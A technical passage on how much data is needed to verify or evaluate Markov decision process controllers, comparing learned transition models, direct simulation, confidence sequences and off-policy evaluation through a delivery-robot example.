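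Systems that wait a long time before anything happens need much more accurate row estimates. For example, suppose a robot at a junction turns left with probability 0.001 at each step, turns right with probability 0.001, and otherwise waits. It eventually turns left with probability 0.5. If the estimates are 0.0005 for left and 0.0015 for right, the L1 error is only 0.001, but the computed probability of turning left is 0.25. The bound on the error is 0.5, only twice the actual error. The bound also holds with the true and estimated tables exchanged, so the analyst can calculate c from the estimates and keep sampling until the bound is small enough, provided the limits on the row errors hold at every sample size.

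The condition about zeros means that the analyst has to know which transitions exist. If 50 passages through the doorway happen to include no collisions, the probability estimated from observed frequency is 0, so a collision is impossible in the model. Laplace smoothing prevents this by adding a small number to the count of every transition known to exist. With three possible next states and 0.1 added to each count, the estimated collision probability becomes 0.1/50.3, or about 0.002.

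The guarantee doesn't extend to properties with probabilities inside them, such as "after one step, the robot is in a state from which the collision probability is at most 1/19". One step from the corridor leads either back to the corridor or to the doorway. For the robot that always goes fast, the true collision probability is exactly 1/19 from both states, so the property has probability 1. If the model overestimates the collision probability from both states by even one in a billion, both exceed the 1/19 limit and the property has probability 0 in the model.

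Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes the order and repetition of events along a run, and a finite amount of data can't make a model accurate for all its formulas. Suppose someone sends the robot out again after every delivery or collision. The true chance of a collision at the doorway is 0.05, but the model has 0.051. An enormous but finite LTL formula can express that more than 50,500 of the first million passages end in a collision. That event has a probability of about 1% in the true system and 99% in the model. If the estimate improves to 0.0501, a longer formula about the first hundred million passages has the same gap in probability.

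A time limit removes the difficulty, because the bound of nη/2 holds for every LTL formula decided within n steps. In this example, the formulas on which the model fails take at least a million steps to decide.

Choosing the LTL formula beforehand helps too, even without a time limit. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents an algorithm that learns policies for one chosen objective. It also describes earlier methods with similar guarantees, each of which needs a generative model or some advance knowledge of the transitions.

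For a single property like "the robot collides before it docks", the analyst can get a model for the price of counting. Suppose 1,000 complete runs include 1,050 passages through the doorway, of which 51 end in a collision, 50 send the robot back to the corridor and 949 lead to the dock. In the model built from these frequencies, the collision probability y from the doorway satisfies

y = 51/1,050 + (50/1,050) × y,

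which gives y = 0.051. The robot always passes through the doorway before it can collide or dock, so this is also the probability from the start, and it equals the fraction of runs that ended in a collision. The agreement is exact because the robot leaves the corridor or doorway once for every time it arrives there. The observed visits therefore satisfy the same balance equations as the expected visits in the estimated chain.

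For this property, the model therefore has the same error as direct simulation, and the same number of runs is enough for both. The other rows have no such guarantee. If only two of the 1,000 runs went through a side corridor, its row is based on about two samples. This small sample hardly affects the collision probability from the start, but it could badly mislead someone who later uses the table to plan a route through that corridor.

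## How the number of properties changes the choice

In the running example, learning a transition model accurate enough for any later reward takes about 2 × 10¹² transition samples, while certifying one controller by direct simulation takes 1.5 million. Dividing the first number by the second to find when the model takes less data is misleading, because it assumes that the analyst collects new data for every property. Under that assumption, the model takes less data after about 1.3 million certificates, or after 2,000 rewards if each property requires finding the best policy for a new reward, at 10⁹ samples per reward.

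### Scoring the same runs many times

A stored run lists the states it visited and the actions the controller took, so the analyst can score the same run for a collision, battery use and a blocked doorway. Checking more properties this way lowers only the confidence that all the estimates are accurate. If each of 1,000 estimates has up to a 5% chance of missing by more than ε, up to 50 of them miss on average.

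To make all K estimates correct at once with probability 1−δ, the analyst allows each one a failure probability of only δ/K. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the total stays below δ. The number of runs becomes

n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating K = 1,000 properties from one shared batch, all to within ε = 0.01 with an overall failure probability of at most δ = 0.05, takes 52,984 runs, compared with 18,445 for a single property. Using a separate batch of 18,445 runs for each property would take 18.4 million runs in total and would still guarantee each estimate only individually. For a million properties, a shared batch needs 87,522 runs.

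The union bound holds even when the estimates are dependent. Estimates of overlapping properties, such as a collision within three steps and a collision within four, tend to miss together, so the real risk that at least one misses is lower than the bound.

For the running example, the same change to Hoeffding's formula gives the cost of evaluating one controller from one start state under many rewards, each to within 0.1:

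| Rewards to evaluate | Runs | Transition samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,771 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 65,412 | 4.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 108,052 | 7.1 million |
| every reward on the 1,000 states | 4.3 million | 284 million |

The last row covers infinitely many rewards, but a finite list is enough to prove it. A controller's value is the sum over all states of the expected discounted visits to each state times its reward, so the error is linear in the reward and is largest for some reward that is 0 or 1 in every state. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rewards, and setting K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the formula makes the logarithm about 697.

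For one controller and one start state, learning the whole model is not justified, however many rewards there are. The runs must be long enough for the property with the longest time limit, and there must be enough of them for the property with the smallest allowed error.

### When each property needs its own controller

Runs of one controller give no information about actions it never takes, so they aren't enough to find the best controller for each of 1,000 rewards. With a generative model, the plug-in method can use the same samples for every reward. Reducing the failure probability for each reward to δ/1,000 raises a logarithm such as ln(SA/δ) from 12.2 to 19.1. Ignoring constants, about 1.6 × 10⁹ samples are then enough for all 1,000 rewards, whereas a separate batch of 10⁹ for each would take 10¹².

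Without a generative model, the runs have to reach every state that any of the rewards might make important. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) proposes an algorithm for this called UCBZero. While exploring, it treats every reward as zero and gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. It always takes the action with the highest estimated total of future bonuses, which leads it towards states it has rarely visited. Once the N tasks are known, it replays the stored transitions with each task's rewards to learn a policy for that task.

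They claimed that log(N) × H⁵SA/ε² runs are enough. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, found an error in the proof, which assumes that a policy's values are independent of the data used to compute that policy. According to Wu and colleagues, a guarantee over all value functions would repair the proof but raise SA back to S²A. Their own algorithm avoids the problem and needs about log(N) × H⁴SA/ε² runs when the transition probabilities can change from step to step.

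Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to H³SA/ε², ignoring logarithms, which is the best possible rate even for a single known reward. Their result covers any list whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. The algorithm first estimates how often different policies visit each state and action at each step. It then looks for a mixture of policies that keeps the following sum small for every policy π:

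Σ P(π visits) / P(the mixture visits), over all steps, states and actions.

If π is the mixture itself, every ratio is 1 and the sum is HSA. An old result from the design of experiments shows that some mixture keeps the sum at or below HSA for every policy, and the algorithm uses one that keeps it at or below 2HSA. No policy can then depend heavily on places that the data barely cover. Once the rewards are given, the planner subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, and the penalty is larger where there are fewer samples.

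These rates hold only when ε is small enough for the 1/ε² term to dominate. For S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that term is 10⁹ runs. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* gives the 1/ε term in Li and colleagues' bound as H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or 10²³ runs. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm in that paper reduces the 1/ε term to H⁴S²A/ε, or 10¹² runs.

But the guarantee for every possible reward also takes about 10¹² runs at this accuracy, so the proven bounds for a short list save no runs here. In Ridel and Cohen's bound, the main term is larger than the other only when ε is below 1/(HS), or 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the bound of Li and colleagues, the threshold is about 10⁻¹⁵. These are upper bounds, so a short list may need far less data, and Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap between the known bounds at low accuracy.

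The factor log N is unavoidable if the rewards must also be estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a system whose transition probabilities the learner already knows, so only the N reward functions are left to estimate. In verification, the properties are usually written down exactly, so the rewards are known and the proof doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor is needed in that case.

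### Rewards that combine a few known ones

Many lists of rewards are long only because people weigh the same few concerns differently. Wu and colleagues give the example of car passengers, some of whom want a steady ride while others want fast acceleration. The delivery robot's owner might combine collision damage, delay and battery use in infinitely many proportions, but three weights are enough to describe each combination.

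For a fixed controller, estimating its value under each of the three rewards is enough to estimate its value under any weighted average of them. The value of a weighted average of rewards is the same weighted average of their values, so its error can't exceed the largest of the three errors. Planning is harder because the best policy changes with the weights, and the best policies for the individual rewards may all be poor compromises. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues in which the weights kept changing, the best single policy in hindsight lost value at a steady rate, while their algorithm's average loss per run fell.

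A covering argument extends the union bound to all possible weights. If each of three weights changes by at most 1/3,000, the total reward over 10 steps changes by at most 10 × 3/3,000 = 0.01. A grid with this spacing has about 3,000³, or 2.7 × 10¹⁰, points, and every combination lies close to one of them. The logarithm of that number is only 24. With d known rewards the logarithm is proportional to d, and Wu and colleagues show that about

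min{d, S} × H³SA/ε²

runs are enough when ε is small.

The factor stops growing at S because the proof can cover the value functions instead of the weights. A value function assigns one number to each state. With 1,000 states, values between 0 and 10 and a spacing of 0.01, a grid over the value functions has about 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ points, and the natural logarithm of that count is about 6,900. The same grid works for any set of rewards, however large. Zhang and colleagues covered the rewards themselves, which have HSA entries, and got a looser bound with a factor of S²A².

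Without such structure, ln K reaches S only when the list of K properties is enormous. For S = 1,000, K must be about 10⁴³⁴. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the proof that S²A is unavoidable uses a number of rewards exponential in S. It therefore doesn't rule out methods that need much less data for any list short enough to write down.

Wu and colleagues show that the factor min{d, S} is also necessary. They adapt the tree of junctions behind the S²A result to prove a lower bound of min{d, S} × H²SA/ε². With d known rewards on d end states, the learner has to classify only those d states at each junction. But a later reward must be able to direct the learner to any one of about S junctions, and d rewards are too few to mark each junction separately. The proof uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that a space with dimension of order log S contains S nearly perpendicular directions.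 Weights along one of these directions give a reward close to 1 at one junction and close to 0 at all the others.

### Properties chosen after looking at the data

The union bound requires the list of properties to be independent of the runs, but properties can still be added after the runs are finished. For example, if an insurer who has seen no results asks about a property a year after the test, the analyst can answer using the old runs. To allow for an unknown number of such questions, the analyst can give the k-th one a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)), because these probabilities add up to at most δ.

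The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst looks at the data before choosing the property. For example, every recorded run satisfies the property "the run follows one of the recorded paths", so its estimated probability is 1, but in a large system its true probability may be close to 0. The analyst checks only this property, but used the data to choose it from a huge number of possible ones.

Searching for an interesting result causes the same kind of overestimate as choosing the best-looking of ten actions. Suppose an analyst checks 18,445 runs against 1,000 unrelated properties, each of which holds with probability 0.5, and reports only the property with the highest estimate. That estimate is typically about 0.012 too high, which exceeds the 0.01 error bound from the formula for one property. The analyst should have set K to 1,000, the number of properties examined, rather than 1, the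 number reported.

When an analyst can't list the candidate properties in advance, the simplest remedy is to collect fresh runs for each new property. The analyst can then use everything learned so far to choose the next property, but must collect a full batch of runs each time.

The analyst needs less held-out data if all the questions are chosen in one round. The analyst explores one batch freely, writes down the questions, and only then tests them all on a second, unopened batch. If the results suggest another question, the second batch no longer counts as held out for that question.

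Hiding the details makes the second batch last longer. Suppose the analyst sees only a pass or a fail for each property and uses these verdicts to choose the next one. Up to the thousandth question there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of verdicts, and each sequence leads to one next question. The union bound can cover all of these possible questions in advance. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the costs for 1,000 properties are:

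| How the properties arise | What the analyst does | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| before any data | scores one batch | 52,984 |
| from a separate exploratory batch | scores an unopened batch once | 52,984, plus the exploratory batch |
| from earlier pass-or-fail verdicts | reuses one hidden batch | 3.5 million |
| from everything seen so far | draws a fresh batch each time | 53 million |

A uniform guarantee holds for all the properties at once, so the analyst can choose a property before or after seeing the data. For one controller and the property "after 50 steps the robot is in one of these states", there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of states, and 3.5 million runs are enough to cover all of them, even if the analyst studies every run before choosing. For planning, Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm also works for rewards that an adversary designs after seeing the data, but the number of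 runs it needs then grows at the higher rate of H³S²A/ε².

Engineers who tune a reward by hand may plan with the stored data, see the controller do something odd, change the reward and plan again. Each new reward then depends on the data through the previous controller, so a guarantee for a list of rewards fixed in advance doesn't cover it. As with any planned policy, 22,771 fresh runs can certify the final controller's value, but not that the controller is the best one.

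### Evaluating several controllers under several rewards

Worst-case rates are the same for equally long lists of properties, although some lists need much less data than others. Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, study how the amount of data needed depends on the particular system, policies and rewards. Their learner chooses the actions in one long run, from which it must estimate the value of every listed policy at every state under each of that policy's rewards.

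The central quantity is the value deviation ρ(s), the largest difference between the value at any single state and the expected value at the next state after s. If all states have similar values, ρ is small and errors in the transition probabilities do little harm. For small δ, the required number of steps is at most about log(1/δ) times a constant multiple of

max γ²ρ(s)² / ( ε²(1−γ)² ω(s, π(s)) ),

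where the maximum runs over all states s and all listed pairs of policy π and reward, and ω(s, π(s)) is the fraction of steps that the learner spends in s taking π's action. The learner chooses its behaviour to make this maximum as small as possible.

Russo and Pacchiano conclude that the number of samples needed depends on the hardest pair of policy and reward, not on the sum over all pairs. This helps when evaluating many rewards under one policy, because they all use the same samples, but it helps less when the policies act differently. If one controller passes the doorway fast and another slowly, and each evaluation needs 10,000 samples of its own doorway row, the learner needs 20,000 passages. In the formula, each action then has a smaller ω.

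They also prove a lower bound for every method as δ goes to zero. Computing this bound requires solving an optimisation problem that is hard to solve directly, so their algorithm, MR-NaS, minimises the simpler expression instead. They leave open how far that expression can be from the lower bound.

The limit of small δ also leaves out a large term. MR-NaS stops when its evidence exceeds a threshold that contains log(1/δ) plus a term of at least (S−1)SA. In the running example, log(1/δ) is 3 and the other term is at least 9.99 million. The threshold includes this term even if the list contains only one policy and one reward, because the proof uses a confidence region for the whole transition model. At ordinary confidence levels, the theorem therefore doesn't show that a short list needs little data in a large system.

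The experiments used four small environments, with 30 random seeds each and three policies per seed. MR-NaS estimated the policies' values accurately in all four, both for finite sets of rewards and for a basis of rewards from which all others can be built. Two earlier exploration methods had mixed results, and one, GVFExplorer, tended to do worse where random actions rarely reach the reward. All the value estimates were calculated from the learned transition frequencies, so the same model could be used for every policy and reward.

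### When the answers determine the model

Answering enough questions exactly is equivalent to knowing the transition model. Take one fixed policy and, for each state, a reward that pays 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Put the 1,000 resulting value functions side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let P be the policy's transition table. The equation for values becomes V = I + γPV, where I is the identity matrix, so

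P = (I − V⁻¹)/γ.

These 1,000 value functions determine all 999,000 free entries of the chain. Ten policies that together cover all the actions have 10,000 such value functions, which determine the whole MDP.

Answers accurate only to within 0.1 can leave the transition model almost unknown, because a typical entry in the model is far smaller than 0.1. This is why 1,000 such answers can require only 4.3 million samples.

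Longer and more finely balanced questions reveal more about the transition model. Richens and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals contain a model of its environment. The model can be recovered by offering the agent bets on how often a transition will occur. Suppose the robot will pass the doorway fast 1,000 times, and the agent can bet on at most k collisions or on more than k. A perfect agent takes the more likely bet, so if the collision probability is 0.05, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises to about 50. The switching point gives the probability to within about 0.001.

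Even if the agent only achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, it must choose correctly whenever one bet is more than twice as likely to win as the other. It therefore switches bets somewhere between about 47 and 53 collisions, which gives the probability to within about 0.003. Longer bets give more precision. Anyone could work out the transition table from these choices without observing the system again, so an agent that reliably meets such goals must have had at least as much information as is needed to learn the table to that precision.

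### Evidence about real lists of properties

Which of these cases matters in practice is an empirical question. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both argue that practical lists are usually short, but they support this only with examples. One example is a robot that must learn to reach every state at every step. Its list has SH tasks, or 10,000 for S = 1,000 and H = 10, and the natural logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2.

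Records from verification projects would be better evidence if they showed, for each property, when someone wrote it, whether that person had already seen results, which controller it concerned, and whether it was a new combination of existing costs. These details matter much more than the total number of properties.

Suppose such a record listed 2,000 properties of one controller, and people had written 1,950 of them before the first run. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one batch of 56,449 runs would cover those 1,950, and a fresh batch for each of the other 50 would bring the total to about 2.9 million. If people had written all 2,000 after studying earlier results, fresh batches would take 113 million runs, and a uniform guarantee could require fewer.

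## One fixed policy, the worst policy and every policy

Controllers can vary as well as properties. An owner may install new software after the test or let users adjust the existing software, so a certificate may have to cover policies that nobody has written yet. For one property, an analyst can aim for three kinds of certificate. The figures below are for the running example, with a reward that measures damage, so a high value is bad.

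| Certificate | What it guarantees | Transition samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | the value of this controller, to within 0.1 | 1.5 million |
| Worst policy | the highest value any policy can have, to within 0.1 | 10⁹ |
| Every policy | the value of each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, all to within 0.1 | 10¹² |

The last two figures are worst-case rates without constants and logarithms.

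### A limit on the worst policy

To show that no policy is unsafe, the analyst only needs the highest value of any policy. Finding it is a planning problem where the goal is to do the most damage, so the planning rate of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) applies here too. Similar rates hold for runs with a time limit. Unbounded reachability has no discount factor to put into the formula, and the amount of data it needs depends on how quickly runs end.

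For the four-state delivery robot, the worst policy always goes fast and collides with probability 1/19, or about 0.053. No policy has a higher probability, even if it alternates between speeds or picks one at random. If the analyst estimates the collision probability at slow speed as 0.001 when it is really 0.022, the certificate "no policy collides with probability above 0.06" is still correct. An error in the slow-speed estimate could matter only if it pushed the estimate above 1/19.

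### Why covering every policy costs more

A certificate for every policy doesn't allow such errors. The simplest way to get one is a union bound over all A^S deterministic policies. This makes the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula grow linearly with S, raising it from 3.7 to about 2,306 in the running example.

The union bound doesn't prove that the extra data are necessary, because the errors for different policies might rise and fall together. They don't always do so, as the following example shows. Suppose an action sends a robot to one of 1,000 rooms, each with probability 0.001. In each room the robot can press a button for a reward of 1 or do nothing for a reward of 0. Each set of rooms in which the robot could press the button defines one policy, whose value is the probability of landing in that set.

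The analyst observes the action 100,000 times. The estimated value of a policy that presses only in 500 rooms chosen beforehand has a standard error of 0.0016. However, a policy that presses only in rooms that appeared more often than expected has a true value of about 0.50 and an estimated value of about 0.54. The largest error over all policies is the total variation distance between the estimated row and the true one, so the required sample size again includes a factor of S.

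The highest value is easy to find in this example because the policy that presses in every room has value 1 whatever the transition probabilities are. The overestimated policy has a much lower value.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea to prove a lower bound. (OPE stands for offline policy evaluation.) Their data are n recorded runs of H steps, all from one logging policy. Let d_m be the smallest average probability, among the state-action pairs that the logging policy visits at all, that a recorded step shows that pair. Estimating the values of all policies to within ε then takes on the order of

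H²S / (d_m ε²)

runs in the worst case. The most even coverage possible has d_m = 1/(SA), which turns the bound into H²S²A/ε². With H = 10, this is 10¹¹ runs, or 10¹² transition samples. One fixed reward is enough to produce the factor of S, because the policies can do what a choice of rewards did in the reward-free setting.

### Policies close to the best

Yin and Wang also prove that the factor disappears from the main term if the guarantee covers only policies that look nearly optimal. A policy qualifies if its estimated value is within √(H/S) of the best estimated value at every state and step. The rate is then H²/(d_m ε²), the same as for planning. In the running example, the tolerance is 0.1 and the guarantee needs 10⁸ runs, or 10⁹ transition samples.

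The reason is that all these policies have almost the same value function. Let V be the best estimated values and W the estimated values of another policy in the group. The one-step error for W splits into two parts:

(P̂ − P)W = (P̂ − P)V + (P̂ − P)(W − V).

A single bound on the first part covers every policy in the group. With N samples per row, the L1 error of a row is about √(S/N), so the second part is at most about √(S/N) × √(H/S) = √(H/N), and S cancels. The policies can act very differently, as long as their values are close.

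V depends on the data too, so the proof needs an altered MDP like the one in the planning proof. With a time limit, a state has H values, one for each number of steps left, and a grid over all of them would multiply the logarithm by H. Yin and Wang avoid the grid by giving the absorbing state its true optimal values, which don't depend on the samples. This leaves a small mismatch that adds a term of about H^2.5 √S/(d_m ε) to the number of runs. At ε = 0.1 that term is 10⁹ runs, ten times the main term, and it stays larger until ε falls below 0.01.

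### Whether the extra factor is avoidable

The lower bound for all policies covers only model-based methods, which estimate a transition table and compute every value from it. Yin and Wang write that "any algorithm" must estimate each transition probability accurately, but their theorem doesn't establish this. A proof for all methods would show that no estimator can avoid the factor in the worst case.

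A short argument appears to extend the lower bound to methods that don't build a transition table. Suppose such a method reports a value for every policy, each within ε of the truth. A search for any transition table whose computed values are all within ε of the reported ones will succeed, because the true table qualifies. The values computed from the table it finds are then within 2ε of the truth. The search would be hopelessly slow, but it uses no new data. Any such method therefore yields a model-based method with at most twice the error, so the lower bound applies to the original method with a constant four times smaller.

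In a system where each action has at most k possible next states, the L1 error of a row is about √(k/N), so the number of samples needed per row depends on k rather than S. Kueffner and colleagues list 15 benchmark models with up to 345,120 states, each averaging between 1.00 and 2.92 possible next states per action. If every action in the running example had three possible next states, the explicit bound would fall from 2.7 × 10¹² samples to about 9 × 10¹⁰. Counting next states is therefore more informative for a real project than the worst-case theorem.

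### Checking an MDP with intervals

The planning theorems can't certify a number, so tools for statistical model checking usually compute one from the data. They sample transitions, infer a confidence interval for each transition probability, solve the resulting interval MDP (the set of all MDPs whose probabilities lie in those intervals), and repeat.

Suppose the data for the fast action at the doorway give probability intervals of 0.04 to 0.06 each for a return to the corridor and a collision, and 0.89 to 0.91 for reaching the dock. The solver finds the highest collision probability by starting every entry at its lower limit and giving the remaining probability to the worst next states first. The collision gets 0.06 and the return gets 0.05, so the robot collides with probability 0.06/0.95, or 0.063. The most favourable table gives 0.04/0.95, or 0.042. If the slow action's collision probability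 is at most 0.033, the worst policy's collision probability lies between 0.042 and 0.063. In larger systems, the solver repeats this assignment for every state and action until the values converge.

If all the intervals are correct, the true table lies in the set, so the analyst can bound the value of any policy in the same way, including one chosen after looking at the data. The bounds will be wide for policies that visit poorly sampled states.

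### Stopping when the answer looks precise

Tools repeat the three steps until the final interval is narrow enough, and most published methods use the full error probability δ in every round. Because the data determine when the tool stops, this undermines the methods' guarantees. Kueffner and colleagues prove that a guarantee holds for every possible stopping rule if and only if the intervals at all sample sizes are simultaneously correct with probability at least 1−δ.

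They also prove that the usual intervals can fail this condition. For a fair coin, the probability that every interval in an endless series contains 0.5 is zero. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed fraction of heads after t tosses strays from 0.5 by close to √(2 ln ln t) standard deviations infinitely often. This distance grows without limit, while the width of an ordinary interval is a fixed number of standard deviations.

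This growth is slow, passing the 1.96 standard deviations of a textbook interval at about 900 tosses and the 2.7 of Hoeffding's interval only at about 10¹⁷. That helps explain why Kueffner and colleagues couldn't make the existing Hoeffding-based programs fail reliably. For Clopper–Pearson intervals, they cite earlier work showing that this kind of stopping is unsound for some parameters.

One repair is to divide δ among the rounds. Ashok and colleagues give half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on. But if an analyst halves δ this way and checks after every 100 samples, the error allowance in Hoeffding's formula never falls below 0.059, because the logarithm in the formula grows as fast as the sample. Longer gaps between checks solve this but delay stopping. Reducing δ more slowly, by giving round i a share proportional to 1/i², also works.

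### Confidence sequences

Dividing δ ignores that successive rounds share most of their data. A confidence sequence accounts for this. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against each candidate value q of an unknown probability.

The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. Before each observation, the gambler predicts the probability of the event from the earlier observations only. After it, the gambler's money is multiplied by the predicted probability of what happened, divided by its probability under q. If q is the true value and the prediction is u, the average multiplier is

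q × (u/q) + (1−q) × ((1−u)/(1−q)) = 1.

The gambler therefore makes no profit on average when q is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The analyst rejects every q against which the money has exceeded 1/δ, or 20 for δ = 0.05, and the remaining values form an interval. Because the bound covers the whole sequence of bets, the interval is valid at every sample size at once.

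Suppose 51 of 1,000 robot runs end in a collision. If the gambler begins by treating all probabilities as equally likely, the interval for the collision probability is about 0.029 to 0.081. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data, 0.038 to 0.067, is about half as wide but isn't valid if the analyst stops early.

### Testing values instead of probabilities

Separate intervals waste information when an action has many possible next states. Suppose 10,000 samples of an action lead to each of 100 rooms exactly 100 times, and 50 of the rooms are dangerous. With δ = 0.05 divided among the rooms, the gambler's method allows an error of more than 40% in each probability. The interval MDP then includes a table in which all 50 dangerous rooms are 43% more likely than observed and the others are 43% less likely, so the probability of danger could be as high as 0.72. The data make such a combination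 of errors extremely implausible.

Kueffner and colleagues bet against whole distributions of next states instead. To bound an expected value, they look for the distribution with the lowest expected value among those they haven't rejected. Apart from one boundary case, if every next state r has appeared at least once, that distribution has the form

Q(r) ∝ count(r) / (η + V(r)),

where V(r) is the current value of r. This puts more weight on next states with low values. A computer only has to find the single number η, so it never needs an interval for each probability. The same formula with the signs of the values reversed gives the upper bound. In the example with 100 rooms, it lowers the limit on danger from 0.72 to about 0.61.

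If someone had marked the dangerous rooms before sampling, the same kind of test on a simple yes-or-no outcome would give a limit of 0.52. The margin is larger here because V comes from the same data, so the guarantee must hold for every V at once. The value-based test tightens the intervals, but the amount of data it needs still grows with the number of next states.

### Where the fifty-fold saving comes from

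Confidence sequences let a program update its bounds after every sample. Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among the state-action pairs at the start, then alternate between sampling and solving. In each state, the program picks the action that currently looks best for reaching the target, so it takes few samples of actions that can't affect the highest value.

The experiments compared 20 methods on the 15 models, which include network protocols and small games. Each method ran ten times per model, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. The required precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, so some of the answers were very rough. A method's score on each model was its average number of samples divided by the best method's, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these ratios. A timeout counted as twice the samples of the worst method.

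| Method | Samples relative to the best method per model |
|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 |
| Hoeffding, more frequent checks, halving δ | 22 |
| Hoeffding, reducing δ more slowly | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding, alternating sampling and solving | 3.3 |
| Value-based test, alternating sampling and solving | 1.3 |

The 50-fold saving in the abstract compares the old method with whichever method did best on each model, and a user can't know in advance which one that will be. The value-based test alone has a score of 1.3, so its saving is about 38-fold. On a pursuit game with 613 states, for example, it needed about 317,000 samples, while the old method needed about 10 million.

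Much of the saving has little to do with better statistics. The old method waits for at least 100,000 runs before its first check, which is wasteful on easy models. Changing the schedule and the sampling strategy reduces the score from 50 to 6.8 without replacing Hoeffding's inequality. Alternating between sampling and solving roughly halves the score, and the value-based test reduces it by a further factor of 2.5. The comparison with the old method is otherwise fair, since the researchers fixed a bug in its code and added later improvements. The value-based test timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1.

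### Trying policies at random

An analyst can also search for a bad policy without estimating any transition probabilities. In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) pick policies at random and simulate each one. They store each policy as a single integer. At each step, a hash function combines that integer with the current state, or with the whole history, to determine the action. A policy therefore always takes the same action in the same situation, and the program needs no table of actions.

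Simulating every policy equally often is wasteful. Testing 4,000 policies with ε = δ = 0.01 takes 67,937 runs each, or about 270 million in total. Smart sampling begins with a few runs of many policies, discards those that never produce the event, then repeatedly drops the worse half and gives their runs to the rest. On a wireless network protocol, it took 1.2 million runs, over 200 times fewer. On a coordination problem with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, it estimated minimum probabilities of 0.5 and 0.75 as 0.496 and 0.745.

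The stated confidence applies to the sampled policies, which may not include the true worst one. Smart sampling can therefore prove that an unsafe policy exists but can't prove that none does. D'Argenio and colleagues acknowledge this, and on a self-stabilising algorithm their estimates missed the true extremes by more than the allowed error.

Suppose a robot crashes only if it takes one particular action out of ten in each of ten successive states. Only one policy in 10¹⁰ does this, so a random sample of 4,000 policies would almost certainly miss it. Sampling each action separately in each state would reveal every step of the dangerous path, and a planner could put the steps together. If 3,000 randomly chosen policies are all safe, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of all policies are unsafe, but if there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, nearly 10⁹⁹⁷ could still be unsafe.

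### A short list of policies

Often the owner has a list of K candidate controllers and wants a value for each. In the running example, simulating 1,000 controllers separately with a joint guarantee takes 65,412 runs per controller, or 4.3 billion transition samples in total. With a generative model, the plug-in method needs about 1.6 billion samples, ignoring constants, for any list of 1,000 controllers fixed in advance, so neither method has a clear advantage for a list of this length.

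The same runs can help evaluate several controllers if the controllers behave alike. Suppose two controllers differ only in a side corridor that 1% of runs enter. Their collision probabilities differ by at most 0.01, so an estimate for one is a rough estimate for the other, and only runs that enter the corridor can reveal a difference between them. *Multiple-Policy High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (Dann, Ghavamzadeh and Marinov, 2023) reuses runs in this way and measures the reduction in data by how much the policies overlap.

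*Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) first estimates roughly how often each policy visits each state and action, then chooses where to sample. Let d_k be the visit probabilities of policy k at a given step and μ the probabilities with which the learner samples. The main term of the bound depends on the largest value, over the K policies, of

Σ d_k(s, a)² / μ(s, a), summed over states and actions.

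If all the policies behave identically, μ can match them and the sum is 1. If no two visit the same state-action pair, the best μ divides the samples equally among the policies and the sum is K, so sharing samples does not reduce the number needed.

Many real families of controllers are large but have few adjustable settings. A controller with ten settings of 1,000 possible values each gives 10³⁰ policies. The natural logarithm of that number is 69, compared with 2,303 for all deterministic policies in the running example. An analyst who knows the settings in advance can therefore cover the whole family without increasing the amount of data by the full factor of S.

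## Certifying a new controller from logged data

A short list of controllers is easy to certify if the analyst can run them. Often the analyst can't, because running an untested controller may be expensive, dangerous or unethical. The only data may then be a log of runs by an older controller. Estimating the new controller's value from such a log is called off-policy evaluation.

The target is still a single number, the new controller's collision probability, and 18,445 runs of that controller would be enough to estimate it to within 0.01. But if the delivery robot always passed the doorway fast, its log contains no information about a controller that always goes slowly. The log would have the same distribution whether slow passages end in a collision 2% or 50% of the time.

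### Reweighting recorded runs

If the old controller sometimes took the new controller's actions, the analyst can give more weight to the runs in which it did. Let μ be the logging policy and π the new one. The probability of a run under π is

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Under μ, the transition probabilities are the same and only the action probabilities change. Dividing one expression by the other cancels every unknown transition probability and leaves the weight

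w = [π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂)/μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

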